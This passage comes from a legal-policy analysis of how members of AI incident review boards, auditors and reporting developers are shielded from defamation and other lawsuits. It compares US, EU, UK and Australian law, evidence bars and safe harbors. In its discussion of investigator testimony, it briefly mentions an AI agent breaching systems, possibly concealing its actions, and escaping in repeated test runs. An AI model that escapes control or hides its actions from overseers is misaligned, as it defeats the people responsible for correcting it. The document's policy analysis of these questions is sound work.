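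| Conditions of the 1986 act | Member keeps protection if the investigation and conclusions were reasonable | Member probably loses protection, because known facts would not support the finding | Not enough by itself, though a direct competitor on the panel can weaken the claim to a fair hearing | Potentially very high, with no early appeal and only limited recovery of fees |

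## When the government takes the member's place as defendant

Members who rely on good faith may have to defend that good faith in court, but members who count as US federal employees can usually avoid this. Under the Westfall Act of 1988, the government replaces its employee as the defendant when someone sues over a wrong the employee committed on the job. A defamation claim then almost always fails, because the government has not agreed to pay damages for defamation.

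### From *Barr v. Matteo* to the Westfall Act

In 1953 William Barr, acting head of the federal Office of Rent Stabilization, announced in a press release that he would suspend two officials over a scheme for cashing in unused leave. They sued him for libel and won before a jury. In *Barr v. Matteo* (1959) the Supreme Court reversed, 5–4. The main opinion gave Barr an absolute privilege, which malice could not defeat, because the press release fell within the "outer perimeter" of his duties.

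The Supreme Court limited this kind of immunity in *Westfall v. Erwin* (1988). William Erwin, a civilian warehouse worker at an Army depot in Alabama, sued his supervisors for negligence after badly stored soda ash burned his eyes and throat. The justices held that federal employees were immune from such claims only if the act was within their duties and involved discretion. They added that Congress was in the best position to set the standard.

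Congress passed the Westfall Act within the year. It protects federal employees acting within the scope of their employment, whether or not the act involved discretion, so it could cover a board member who signs a false finding as well as one who loses a laptop on a work trip.

### How substitution works

Suppose the safety manager sues a member of a federal AI board in a California state court. The member gives the papers to the agency, which passes them to the Justice Department. The attorney general, usually acting through a local US attorney, decides whether to certify that the member was acting within the scope of employment. If the attorney general certifies this, the case moves to federal court and the United States replaces the member as defendant, so the member does not have to pay a lawyer.

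The case continues under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, which makes the government liable for many of its employees' wrongs, roughly as a private person would be under the law of the state where the wrong occurred. A judge decides the case without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The manager must first submit a claim to the agency, normally within two years. If the manager sued the member within that time but skipped this step, the court will dismiss the case, and the manager then has 60 days to submit the claim.

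### Claims the government does not pay

The agency will have a good reason to reject the manager's claim. The 1946 act excludes claims arising out of libel, slander, misrepresentation, deceit or interference with contract rights. Judges look at the substance of a complaint, so calling a defamatory finding "negligent" is unlikely to help the manager. In *Art Metal-U.S.A. v. United States* (1985), a federal appeals court also applied the exclusions to injurious falsehood and interference with future business. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Neustadt* (1961) that misrepresentation includes careless statements, so a hospital that bought a model because a board had wrongly called it safe could not recover its losses either.

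The manager can't then go back to suing the member. The Supreme Court settled this in *United States v. Smith* (1991). A baby had suffered severe brain damage at birth in a US Army hospital in Italy, and his family sued the Army doctor in California for negligence. Once the United States replaced the doctor as defendant, the claim failed, because the 1946 act excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. The family argued that if they couldn't sue the government, they should be able to sue the doctor, but the court disagreed by eight votes to one. The same exclusion would defeat a claim by an official at Services Australia who suffered the harm in Australia.

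Claims over mishandled files have a better chance. The 1946 act excludes claims based on a "discretionary function", which courts take to mean a choice involving judgment about public policy. A decision about which incidents to investigate would probably qualify. But in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) the Supreme Court held that an employee who breaks a specific, mandatory rule is not exercising discretion. The 2023 DHS draft for the Cyber Safety Review Board had such a rule, requiring the board to protect documents at least to the federal standard for "moderate impact" information systems. If an AI board had a similar rule and a member copied model weights to an unprotected laptop, the developer could reasonably argue that the government owed it damages.

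A drug company succeeded with a comparable argument after the FDA posted its manufacturing secrets online. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), a federal appeals court let the company's trade secret claims proceed because the agency had no discretion to disclose the information.

The table assumes that the member was acting within the scope of federal employment.

| Claim | Does the United States replace the member? | Can the claimant recover from the United States? |
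|---|---|---|
| Defamation or injurious falsehood | Yes | No |
| Interference with contracts | Yes | No |
| Careless loss of model weights | Yes | Possibly, if the member broke a specific security rule |
| Disclosure of trade secrets, under state law | Yes | Possibly, if the law left no choice about disclosure |
| Disclosure of trade secrets, under federal law | Perhaps not | Unlikely |
| Violation of constitutional rights | No | No; the claim continues against the member |

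The two "no" answers in the last row come from an exception in the Westfall Act. Under this exception, the government does not replace an employee sued for violating the Constitution or a federal statute that separately allows suits against individuals. Members facing constitutional claims must rely on qualified immunity instead. The federal trade secrets statute allows suits against individuals, so a developer might use it to keep a member in the case, although it exempts the government's own lawful activities.

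### Disputes over the certificate

Claimants often challenge the attorney general's certificate because so much depends on it. In *Gutierrez de Martinez v. Lamagno* (1995), a US drug enforcement agent crashed into another car in Colombia, and the people in that car said he was drunk. The US attorney certified that the agent had been acting within the scope of his employment. If the certificate stood, the claim would fail because the accident happened abroad.

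The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a judge could review the certificate. Justice Ginsburg pointed out that the government had a strong incentive to certify, because certifying protected its employee and cost it nothing. The government would have the same incentive in a defamation case against a board member.

*Osborn v. Haley* (2007) began with the kind of claim that could easily arise from an AI investigation. Pat Osborn, who worked for a Forest Service contractor in Kentucky, alleged that Barry Haley, a Forest Service official, had interfered with her job and got her fired. The US attorney certified that Haley had acted within the scope of his employment, but also denied that he had done what she alleged. The trial judge thought the government could not do both, and sent the case back to state court.

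The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the United States remains the defendant unless the judge finds that the employee actually acted outside the scope of employment, and that the case stays in federal court even then. So if a manager accuses a member of leaking a draft, the government can certify on the basis that the leak never happened. A ruling against the certificate can be appealed immediately, unlike a refusal of protection under the 1986 medical peer review act.

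A court can settle these disputes without the questioning that makes qualified protection so expensive. Frank Wuterich, a Marine, sued Congressman John Murtha for defamation over comments to reporters about the killing of Iraqi civilians at Haditha. The trial judge ordered discovery to find out whether Murtha had spoken as part of his job. In *Wuterich v. Murtha* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington set aside that order because, even on Wuterich's account, Murtha had been doing his job. It told the judge to make the United States the defendant in Murtha's place and dismiss the claim.

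The Justice Department can also reverse its position on certification. In 2020 it certified that Donald Trump had acted within the scope of his employment in 2019 when, as president, he publicly denied the writer E. Jean Carroll's accusation of sexual assault. It defended that position under two administrations but declined to certify again in July 2023. A board member whose report embarrassed the administration might worry about being denied a certificate. If the attorney general refuses, the member can ask the court to certify instead, but will probably have to pay a lawyer.

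### Who counts as a federal employee

The 1946 act clearly covers full-time members of a federal board. Its definition of a government employee also includes people acting on behalf of a federal agency "in an official capacity", temporarily or permanently, whether or not the government pays them. An unpaid professor who spends six months on a board could therefore qualify without being a federal employee for other purposes.

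The government has a category, the special government employee, for people it engages for up to 130 days in a year. Herr (2024) told the Senate that seven industry representatives, from companies such as Google and Verizon, were serving on the Cyber Safety Review Board in this category. It exists mainly to apply ethics rules to part-time officials, but it would also help a member show that they worked for the government when they signed the report.

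Contractors are harder to protect because the 1946 act excludes them. To decide who is a contractor, courts ask how closely the government controls the details of the work. In *United States v. Orleans* (1976), the Supreme Court held that federal funding and federal standards did not by themselves make a local agency's workers federal employees. A forensic company that ran its own tests on a model for an AI board would probably be a contractor, as would its staff.

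Some courts have extended the older immunity from *Barr* to contractors. In *Mangold v. Analytic Services* (1996), a federal appeals court applied it to a contractor and its employees who had answered questions in an Air Force investigation. A contractor could use that case as a fallback, but other courts might not follow it.

Unpaid members who do not qualify as employees may still have some protection under the Volunteer Protection Act of 1997, which covers volunteers for governments and nonprofits. It protects them from liability for ordinary carelessness but not for gross negligence, recklessness or deliberate wrongdoing, and it does not replace them with another defendant.

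### The 2023 draft and the 2026 bills

The DHS draft addressed this problem by treating outside members as federal employees under certain laws, although they would not otherwise become employees "by reason of any service on the Board". Those laws included chapter 171 of title 28 of the US Code, which contains the Westfall Act, and any other federal statute on tort liability. Outside members would have had the same protection from defamation suits as the officials on the board, with no requirement of good faith.

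The list also imposed duties on outside members, who would have counted as employees under the criminal laws on bribery, conflicts of interest and disclosure of confidential business information. They would have been barred from taking part personally and substantially in a review in which their employer had a financial interest. A developer could not have won damages for a false finding from a member who worked for a competitor, but that member could have gone to prison for leaking the developer's secrets. This seems a reasonable balance, though prosecution would not compensate the developer.

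The draft would also have had the board send its report to the secretary of homeland security, who would have decided what to make public after considering the protections for voluntarily supplied information. A claimant who objected to the public version would have had to sue either the secretary, who was clearly protected as a federal employee, or the members over what they had written to the secretary.

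The secretary could invite additional people to join the board's work temporarily, but their protection was less secure because the tort clause mentioned only members. An AI specialist invited to help with a single review would have had to rely on the general definition in the 1946 act.

Senator Warner's bill has no such clause and gives its board members no immunity or indemnity. Its only bar on lawsuits protects companies that supply AI to federal agencies when they share information under the bill's security provisions. The U.S. Senate text requires that outside experts not be federal officers or employees. This could describe only who is eligible for appointment, but a claimant would argue that it also describes the experts' status while they serve.

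The members could fairly answer that the bill gives them a fiduciary responsibility to the board and bars them from votes that would directly and materially benefit their employers. A court might still hesitate over an expert chosen for a connection with a developer. Copying the tort clause from the 2023 draft would remove the doubt, though the clause's absence matters less for this board than it would for one that investigates.

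Members would be more clearly covered under Senator Markey's bill, because presidential appointment and Senate confirmation would make them federal officers. Johnson reports that the board would also have its own engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. These specialists would have the same protection if the board employed them, but probably not if it hired them through a contractor.

Because the ROOT CAUSE Act's board would be part of CISA, any CISA employees on it would be covered. Members from outside government would need their status stated clearly in the bill or in their letters of appointment.

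### Leaks, interviews and state boards

The Westfall Act does not protect a member for acts outside the scope of employment, even if the member is clearly a federal employee. Courts determine that scope under state law, or under District of Columbia law for events there. Under District law, courts ask whether the act was the kind of work the person was employed to do, whether it happened at roughly the authorized time and place, and whether the person meant at least partly to serve the employer.

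Courts in Washington have applied this test generously to interviews. In 2003 Congressman Cass Ballenger told a reporter, during a phone call about his separation from his wife, that the Council on American-Islamic Relations was the "fund-raising arm" of Hezbollah. The council sued him for defamation, and in *Council on American Islamic Relations v. Ballenger* (2006) the federal appeals court held that he had been doing his job, because talking to the press was part of it and he wanted to remain effective as a congressman. On the same reasoning, a board chair who answers questions about a report would have a strong case, but an ordinary member who gives an interview against the board's rules would have a weaker one, because dealing with reporters may not be part of the job.

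Whether the government takes the place of a member sued over a leak depends heavily on the member's motive. A member who gives a draft to a reporter to warn the public about a dangerous model might persuade a judge that the aim was partly to serve the board, although breaking a confidentiality rule would make this harder. A member who sells the draft to a competitor would almost certainly not be serving the board.

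Members who leave the board remain protected from suits over their earlier official work, because protection under the Westfall Act depends on the position they held when they did it. But a former member who repeats the finding in a book or podcast is publishing it anew, and would have to rely on ordinary defamation defenses. The Westfall Act also does not bind foreign courts. An American member sued in Australia could ask the Justice Department for help and claim the immunity that international law gives foreign officials, but the Australian court would decide whether that immunity applied.

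The act does not cover state employees either, so a board in California or New York would depend on its own state's rules. Texas has something close to substitution. In *Laverie v. Wetherbe* (2017), a Texas Tech University professor sued a colleague who had told a university official that the professor used eavesdropping devices. The Texas Supreme Court dismissed the claim against her because she had been doing her job, without examining her motives.

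California generally leaves the employee as a defendant, but the public body must usually provide a lawyer and pay any damages. State law defines employees to include unpaid people but not independent contractors. The public body can refuse to defend an employee who acted with actual malice, and a person suing over a report would often allege malice.

### EU officials and outside experts

EU law treats an official's immunity separately from the question of who pays. Protocol No 7 to the EU treaties protects the Union's officials and "other servants" from legal proceedings over official acts, including what they say and write. The immunity continues after they leave, but the institution they worked for must waive it if the waiver would not harm the Union's interests. In *Sayag v Leduc* (1968), the Court of Justice refused to apply the immunity to an engineer who had crashed while driving visitors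 to a nuclear site. Writing an investigation report would be much more clearly an official act than driving a car.

Someone harmed by the report can claim compensation from the Union under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The claimant has to show a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals, actual damage, and a direct causal link between the breach and the damage. Unlike the American act, Article 340 has no exclusion for defamation.

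Yves Franchet and Daniel Byk, two senior officials at the EU's statistics agency, took this route by suing the European Commission after the EU's anti-fraud office investigated them. In *Franchet and Byk v Commission* (2008), an EU court awarded them €56,000, partly for leaks from the investigation. The sum was modest, but a defamation claim against the US government over the same conduct would have failed.

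Outside experts may not have the officials' immunity. The EU's AI Act creates a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a specific risk at EU level. An alert could damage a developer almost as much as a board's finding, especially if it leaked.

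Implementing Regulation 2025/454 sets out how the Commission appoints the panel's experts and how the panel works, but it is unclear whether Protocol No 7 protects them. The Protocol's term "other servants" normally means people with EU staff contracts, so an AI Office employee who acted on an alert would be covered, but a professor who helped write it might not be. A developer could still claim against the Union if a court treated the panel's conduct as the Commission's. The professor's protection would be more certain if the Commission engaged the experts as special advisers, an existing category of EU staff, or if the legislation stated that they were immune.

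The United Nations already has a category for such people, experts on mission, and a defamation case tested their immunity. Param Cumaraswamy, a Malaysian lawyer who reported to the UN on the independence of judges, criticized the Malaysian courts in a magazine interview in 1995. Companies sued him in Malaysia for a total of $112 million. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune because he had been speaking in the course of his UN mission. Malaysian courts had at first refused to accept his immunity, and he spent years defending himself despite his recognized status.

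### Government indemnities

Where there is no substitution or immunity, a government may offer to indemnify members. They remain defendants, and how well they are protected depends on the conditions of the indemnity.

Under the Antideficiency Act, an American agency generally cannot commit itself to pay an unlimited sum that Congress has not appropriated, so a letter promising an outside expert full protection may be unenforceable unless a statute authorizes it. Agencies usually offer something like the Justice Department's policy for its own employees, under which the department may pay a judgment against an employee if the conduct was within the scope of employment and payment is in the government's interest. The department normally does not decide until the employee has lost, and payment depends on available funds. This may reassure a career official, but a professor who joined a board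 on these terms would be taking a considerable risk.

Britain relies more heavily on indemnities because it has no equivalent of the Westfall Act. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 allows a claimant to sue the government over wrongs committed by its servants or agents, but the claimant can also sue the individual. Under the government's code of conduct for board members of public bodies, members who acted honestly and in good faith will not have to pay personally for civil liability arising from their board work, unless they were reckless. The code may not cover a panel that a minister sets up for a single AI incident, so its members would need the same promise in writing before they start.

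Even then, the indemnity would be least useful to a member who lost qualified privilege in an English defamation case because of a finding of malice, although that member would need it most. The same finding would usually also defeat a claim to have acted honestly and in good faith. The indemnity would therefore be more useful for legal costs, settlements and honest mistakes than for damages after such a finding.

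## Keeping reports and investigators' evidence out of lawsuits

Accident investigators also rely on rules that keep their work out of other people's lawsuits, so that witnesses will talk and investigators can move on to the next accident. These rules protect the investigation rather than the people who carry it out, so they don't stop someone blamed in a report from suing its authors.

### Finding causes without assigning blame

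The no-blame model comes from aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standards for air accident investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention. Under Annex 13, the only objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. Courts and regulators deal with blame in separate proceedings. A pilot who expects an honest account to be used in a damages suit will say as little as possible, and other pilots may then repeat the mistake.

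Three kinds of rule can keep a review board's reports and evidence out of lawsuits. If Hugging Face's customers sued OpenAI over the breach, an evidence bar would keep the board's report out of the trial. A limit on testimony would stop the customers from calling the board's investigators to give opinions on the breach's cause. A confidentiality rule would keep the customers from getting the interview notes and logs in the board's files, although they could still ask OpenAI for its own copies of the logs.

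None of these rules would end a defamation suit by the safety manager whom the report accused. Bars on using a report as evidence usually cover claims for harm caused by the accident, but the manager is suing over harm caused by the report. Limits on testimony are meant for investigators who are witnesses in other people's disputes, and a member who is sued is a party. Confidentiality rules could even weaken the member's defense, because the member may be unable to disclose the logs that prove the finding true. A statute for an AI board should therefore let members use confidential material to defend themselves, under seal if necessary.

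### The National Transportation Safety Board

The strictest American evidence bar covers reports by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). Under section 1154(b) of title 49 of the U.S. Code, no part of an NTSB accident report "may be admitted into evidence or used in a civil action for damages" resulting from anything the report mentions. The bar applies to both sides, so an airline cannot rely on a report that clears it.

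NTSB regulations narrow the effect of this rule by distinguishing two kinds of accident report. The "Board accident report" contains the NTSB's conclusions, including the probable cause, and is inadmissible. The "factual accident report" contains what an investigator found, and the NTSB does not object to its use in court. This division was still in force in July 2026, according to *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

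Courts have generally enforced the distinction by looking at which document the evidence came from. In *Chiron v. NTSB* (1999), the federal appeals court in Washington held that no part of the Board's own report is admissible but that investigators' factual reports can be. In *Olympic Air v. Helicopter Tech*, a litigant relied on an expert who had drawn on the Board's report, arguing that the points were purely factual. The judge struck out the report and the parts of the expert's statement that relied on it, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report and Expert Opinion That Relied on It*. The litigant could have avoided this by finding the same facts in an investigator's report.

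The companies that the NTSB criticizes often benefit most from the bar. After a United Airlines DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, in 1989, passengers and their families wanted to use the NTSB's report to support their claims, including claims for punitive damages. United and General Electric, which had made the engines, invoked the statute to try to keep the whole report from the jury, according to *In Re Air Crash Disaster at Sioux City, Iowa* (Northern District of Illinois, 1991).

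The NTSB regulations *Testimony of Board Employees* (2011), better known as Part 835, allow employees to testify only about facts that they gathered firsthand and that are not reasonably available elsewhere. The regulations forbid expert opinions because the Board relies heavily on its investigators' opinions, and a litigant could otherwise get the Board's conclusions into court by questioning the people who helped form them.

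In damages suits, current NTSB employees do not appear in court. They answer written questions or give a deposition (recorded testimony under oath, outside court), normally at their own office. The NTSB's general counsel must first approve the request, and will normally wait until the factual report is public. Because employees may testify only once per investigation, a lawyer who obtains a deposition must tell the lawyers in any related suits so that they can attend. Former employees need no permission and may testify in court, but the limits on what they can say still apply. In criminal cases, too, employees may give only facts.

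Part 835's limits on testimony would suit an AI board, because a major breach could lead to suits by customers, shareholders and several state governments, and a small technical staff could spend years testifying in them. Separating facts from opinions would be harder than in aviation, however. When an agent sent a message or a manager opened an alert is a fact, but whether the agent was trying to hide what it was doing is an inference from its messages. Investigators might also rerun the model 100 times under similar conditions and find that it escaped in 30 of the runs. That count is a fact about the test, but using it to explain the original escape requires expert judgment. NTSB employees may testify about "factual evaluations" in their own reports, and lawyers could argue over whether that phrase covers evidence of this kind. An AI board could reduce such arguments by publishing its logs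 and test results in one document and its explanation of them in another.

The bar could also disadvantage injured people more in AI cases than in aviation. The NTSB tells litigants to find their own experts, which is reasonable when several firms can examine a broken turbine blade. But an outside expert may be unable to examine an unreleased model, and the developer may have changed or deleted it by trial. The case for excluding an AI board's conclusions is therefore stronger if the same law requires developers to preserve the model and its logs, and lets courts order access to them.

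The Chemical Safety Board, which Congress created in 1990 to investigate accidental chemical releases, has a similar but differently worded bar. Its "conclusions, findings, or recommendations" are inadmissible in damages suits over anything mentioned in the Board's report. Since "findings" can include findings of fact, a judge has less reason to admit the factual passages. The statute gives much less protection to material that companies hand over. The public can see most of it unless it would reveal a trade secret. Congress evidently thought an investigator could need an evidence bar without much secrecy.

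### Why British courts admit air accident reports

Britain follows Annex 13 but has no equivalent of section 1154(b) for air accidents. Orlando Rogers died in 2011 when the Tiger Moth biplane carrying him as a passenger crashed. His family sued the pilot, Scott Hoyle, relying on a report by the government's Air Accidents Investigation Branch. Hoyle asked the court to exclude the report. On appeal, the transport secretary and the International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, joined the case to argue that admitting such reports could make witnesses less willing to cooperate.

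In *Rogers v Hoyle* (2014), the Court of Appeal held that the family could use the report because it contained relevant facts and expert opinion, and the trial judge could decide how much weight to give each part. The court also held that experts' evidence in an investigation report falls outside the rule in *Hollington v Hewthorn* (1943), which prevents litigants from using one court's findings to prove the same facts in a later civil case. The British regulations, like Annex 13, described the purpose of the investigation as preventing accidents rather than apportioning blame. That limited the investigators' aims without restricting how a court could use a published report.

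At least in England, a clause stating that an AI board will not assign blame is no substitute for a rule barring its reports from being used as evidence. Without such a rule, members and their staff are more likely to be asked to explain a report in court. They may also be tempted to make their findings vaguer than the evidence justifies, because they expect the report to be used in a lawsuit.

Parliament chose a stricter rule for health care. The Health and Care Act 2022 created a body to investigate safety incidents in England's health services, again without assessing blame or liability. Its reports are inadmissible in most civil, criminal and disciplinary proceedings unless the High Court orders otherwise, which it can do only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm, including the risk that people will be less willing to give information to future investigations. This rule is more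 flexible than the American bar. Applied to AI incidents, it would help a claimant who had no other source of evidence, but an engineer deciding whether to speak frankly could not know whether a judge would later admit the report.

### When a court can order disclosure

Most countries treat witness statements and recordings separately from the published report. Annex 13 protects statements to investigators, cockpit recordings and draft reports, among other records, but a competent authority can release them if it decides the benefit outweighs the likely harm to the current investigation and future ones. The health care act has a similar test for the material its investigators collect.

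A court weighing disclosure can reach different results for different records from the same accident. After a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham Airshow in 2015, killing 11 people, the police wanted evidence from the accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court ordered disclosure of cockpit camera film, which existed whether or not anyone cooperated with the investigation. It refused disclosure of what the pilot had told investigators, because using such statements in a criminal case would be unfair and could discourage others from speaking.

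Courts can order the release of recorded conversations even when a statute protects them. An Air Canada jet landed short of the runway in Halifax during a snowstorm in March 2015, and passengers sued. The pilots could not remember some of what happened in the cockpit, so the passengers asked for the voice recording. In *Transportation Safety Board v. Carroll-Byrne* (2022), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order releasing it to the parties. The recording had a statutory privilege, but the passengers could not get the same information anywhere else. In the United States, a judge can examine an unpublished cockpit recording in private and release part of it if a fair trial requires this.

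In an AI incident, the distinction drawn in the Shoreham case would support releasing agents' logs, which the developer would have kept anyway, and protecting what engineers told the board in interviews. Engineers' messages to one another would be harder to classify. As with cockpit conversation, people might be more guarded if they expected strangers to read their messages. But no special law covers most workplace messages, and giving them to a board should not make them secret. Otherwise a developer could keep awkward evidence from its opponents in a lawsuit by volunteering it to the board.

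### Australia's cyber board, British inspectors and the 2023 draft

Australia already has a board much like those proposed in the United States. The Cyber Security Act 2024 set up its Cyber Incident Review Board, whose reports may not apportion blame or provide a means of determining anyone's liability. The reports also may not allow readers to draw an adverse inference about an entity merely because it was under review. Before publishing a report, the board must redact sensitive material, including commercial secrets and personal information. The redactions would reduce the risk that a manager sues over being named, though colleagues might still recognize the person from the job description.

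Under the act, members are not liable in damages for what they do or fail to do in good faith while performing the board's functions. New Zealand has a similar rule for inquiry members. Australian defamation law gives members further protection from developers, because companies with ten or more employees generally cannot sue for defamation. They can sue for injurious falsehood, but must prove malice.

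The cyber board's chair first asks an entity for information, and can then compel it to produce documents if it was involved in the incident. The act makes only what the entity supplied inadmissible, and only against that entity, in most proceedings. By contrast, the final reports of Australia's transport investigators are themselves inadmissible in civil and criminal cases, though coroners can use them. The admissibility of the cyber board's published report therefore seems to depend mainly on the ordinary law of evidence. A defendant would probably object to the report as hearsay or opinion, but a statutory bar would exclude it with more certainty.

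Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving self-driving vehicles, and these may be the first statutory no-blame investigations of an AI system's decisions. The inspectors' main purpose is to identify and reduce risks, and it is not their role to establish blame or liability. After *Rogers*, such a statement of purpose would not by itself keep an inspector's report out of a civil trial. The act also makes it a crime for the company responsible for a self-driving system to withhold certain safety information from regulators or give them false information. The act thus tries to get the facts partly by punishing concealment, whereas the American proposals rely more on rewarding candor.

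DHS's 2023 draft for the Cyber Safety Review Board has a slightly narrower evidence bar than the NTSB's. It bars any part of a report from being "admitted into evidence" but omits the words "or used". The omission could matter because federal evidence rules often let experts base opinions on inadmissible material. An expert for Hugging Face's customers might therefore have been able to read the board's report and adopt much of its reasoning, which the judge in *Olympic Air* did not allow.

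The draft gave generous protection to companies that cooperated. If a company answered a request from the board, its answer counted as voluntary, and the board could turn to a subpoena only if the answer was deficient. Nobody could obtain a voluntary submission through discovery or use it in court, and the same applied to documents created solely to prepare it. Regulators could not base enforcement action against the company on information they had obtained only through the submission, but they could use that information to write general rules. The submission was exempt from public records laws, and making it did not forfeit the company's trade secret protection.

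These protections had sensible limits. Litigants could still have obtained a developer's ordinary emails and logs from the developer through discovery. Prosecutors could have used the submitted information to investigate a cyber incident as long as they did not disclose the submission. The board could have withheld subpoenaed material from the public where other laws allowed, but would not have been required to.

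The DHS draft included no rule on members' testimony. General DHS regulations govern when the department's employees may testify, but the draft treated outside members as employees only under certain listed laws, which did not include these regulations. Litigants could have argued that an outside member had to answer questions about the report like any other expert. A short clause based on Part 835 would have prevented that argument.

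| Investigators | Can claimants use the published report in a damages suit? | Material supplied to investigators |
|---|---|---|
| NTSB | No, but they can use separate factual reports | Much of it becomes public; special limits cover cockpit recordings |
| Chemical Safety Board | No, as to conclusions, findings and recommendations | Mostly public, except trade secrets |
| British air accident investigators | Yes | Statements and recordings protected unless a court orders disclosure |
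| English health care investigators | Only if the High Court allows it | Protected, with exceptions that include a High Court order |
| Australia's Cyber Incident Review Board | Depends mainly on ordinary evidence law | Inadmissible against the supplier in most proceedings |
| Cyber Safety Review Board (2023 draft) | No | Protected if voluntary; no special protection if subpoenaed |

### Two readings of the ROOT CAUSE Act

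The two press accounts of the House bill's liability clause would lead to different results in court. Infosecurity Magazine's version is the usual no-blame clause, which restricts only the board. If the board found that OpenAI's weak controls had caused the Hugging Face breach, Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI. It might also offer the report as evidence, unless another clause or the rules of evidence barred it.

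ExecutiveGov's version rules out liability "based on its findings". Courts could read this as barring the use of the findings as evidence, so Hugging Face would have to prove its case from other sources. OpenAI might argue more broadly that nobody could hold it liable for conduct the board had identified. Under that reading, a company would have reason to welcome an investigation and confess as much as possible, since each finding would remove a possible lawsuit.

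The sponsors more likely intend the first version. It matches the promise in Senator Markey's bill to investigate without assigning fault, and a bill that abolished victims' claims would probably have attracted more attention. But neither account quotes the clause, and the bill's wording matters more than either summary. If Congress wants an evidence bar, it can copy section 1154(b), including the words "or used", and should also state that the findings do not affect anyone's underlying rights.

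### Safe harbors for developers that report

A review body often begins with what a developer chooses to tell the government. In October 2026, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that asks developers to keep tamper-resistant logs, analyze root causes and share information about incidents and near misses. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this creates a difficulty, because a candid report sets out what failed and what the engineers knew at the time, which a plaintiff or prosecutor would also want to establish.

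Lawmakers can respond with a safe harbor, which protects a company that meets certain conditions. The narrowest kind stops people from suing a company merely because it sent a report. A stronger kind also prevents the report from being used in court, and some also limit the penalties a regulator can impose. The broadest kind would remove liability for the incident itself, which is much harder to justify when outsiders have been harmed.

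U.S. law has protected railroads' accident reports since 1910. Under the U.S. Code's *Reports not evidence in civil actions for damages*, nobody may use a railroad's own accident report in a damages suit over a matter the report mentions. An injured passenger can still sue and prove the same facts with other evidence. This is a good precedent for AI incidents because it protects a company's report without shielding the company from liability for the accident.

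In aviation, reporting a mistake can limit the penalty for it. Pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration will generally not fine a pilot or suspend the pilot's license over an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and had no other violation in the previous five years. The arrangement does not cover accidents or crimes. The system receives around 100,000 reports a year, which suggests that modest protection is enough to get people to report many mistakes, at least when they trust the body collecting the reports.

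Senator Markey's bill would apply part of this approach to cybersecurity. ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe* reports that the bill's anonymized system would be open to individuals as well as organizations and would cover events that could have exposed sensitive information or disrupted critical systems. Anonymity may work less well for frontier AI than for pilots. Only a few companies train the largest models, so the details of an unusual escape could identify the developer.

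Another House bill would make reporting compulsory. Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* reports that developers of designated models would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about dangerous activity. They could file an initial report in good faith and complete it later, which helps because early accounts of an incident are often wrong. The bill would protect sensitive information but permit sharing with law enforcement. The bill's text, *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Rep. Moran's office, 2026), excludes some behavior that occurs only because a test was designed to provoke it, so developers would have less reason to avoid tough safety tests.

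The White House has been moving toward leniency, but its position on developers is unclear. In October 2026 Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's AI task force, said about AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible". MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) adds that the task force was considering mandatory reporting. On November 12 the task force discussed how critical infrastructure providers, such as banks and energy companies, could report attacks and vulnerabilities "without fear of legal consequences", according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*.

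Accounts of that November position disagree about who would benefit. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* reports that the task force was encouraging regulators not to punish the victims of attacks, companies whose defenses AI had overwhelmed. But Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic account of a Bloomberg report, cites an unnamed official who said the aim was to get AI companies to report serious incidents. Agencies were to limit liability for 12 months, possibly longer.

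It is safer to assume that the relief is for companies that suffer attacks, because Geller quotes the task force directly and the statement that CNA describes also concerns infrastructure providers. Hugging Face would qualify more easily than OpenAI. A developer might qualify if someone else's agents broke into its systems, but reporting an attack by its own agent might not bring the same treatment.

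Relief from an agency would also be weaker than a statute, because an agency's decision not to bring an enforcement case does not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs. The 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act protects companies from some private suits, and CNA reports that it covers defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance rules. The act was due to expire in December 2026. Even if Congress renews it, it covers sharing information about threats and defenses and does not excuse a developer for harm its own agent caused.

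## Auditors, company-appointed panels and other private reviewers

Many people who review AI incidents will work for private organizations, and most protections governments give their own officials will not cover them. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face breach at OpenAI's invitation. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire outside auditors, and a bill in Congress would license firms to assess the biggest developers. Private reviewers' findings could be as damaging as a public board's, but their legal position depends heavily on who appointed them.

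A statute can protect a private reviewer as fully as a public one, because a legislature can take away other people's right to sue. A government contract may also help, since a private expert whom a government hires for a particular task can share its officials' qualified immunity from constitutional claims. A license protects a reviewer much less. Doctors and stockbrokers need licenses too, and people regularly sue them. A company that invites a reviewer in can waive its own right to sue, but not the rights of a safety manager whom the reviewer blames.

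### Auditors under the White House Accord and Illinois law

Six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Each promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). The companies later agreed to hire these auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

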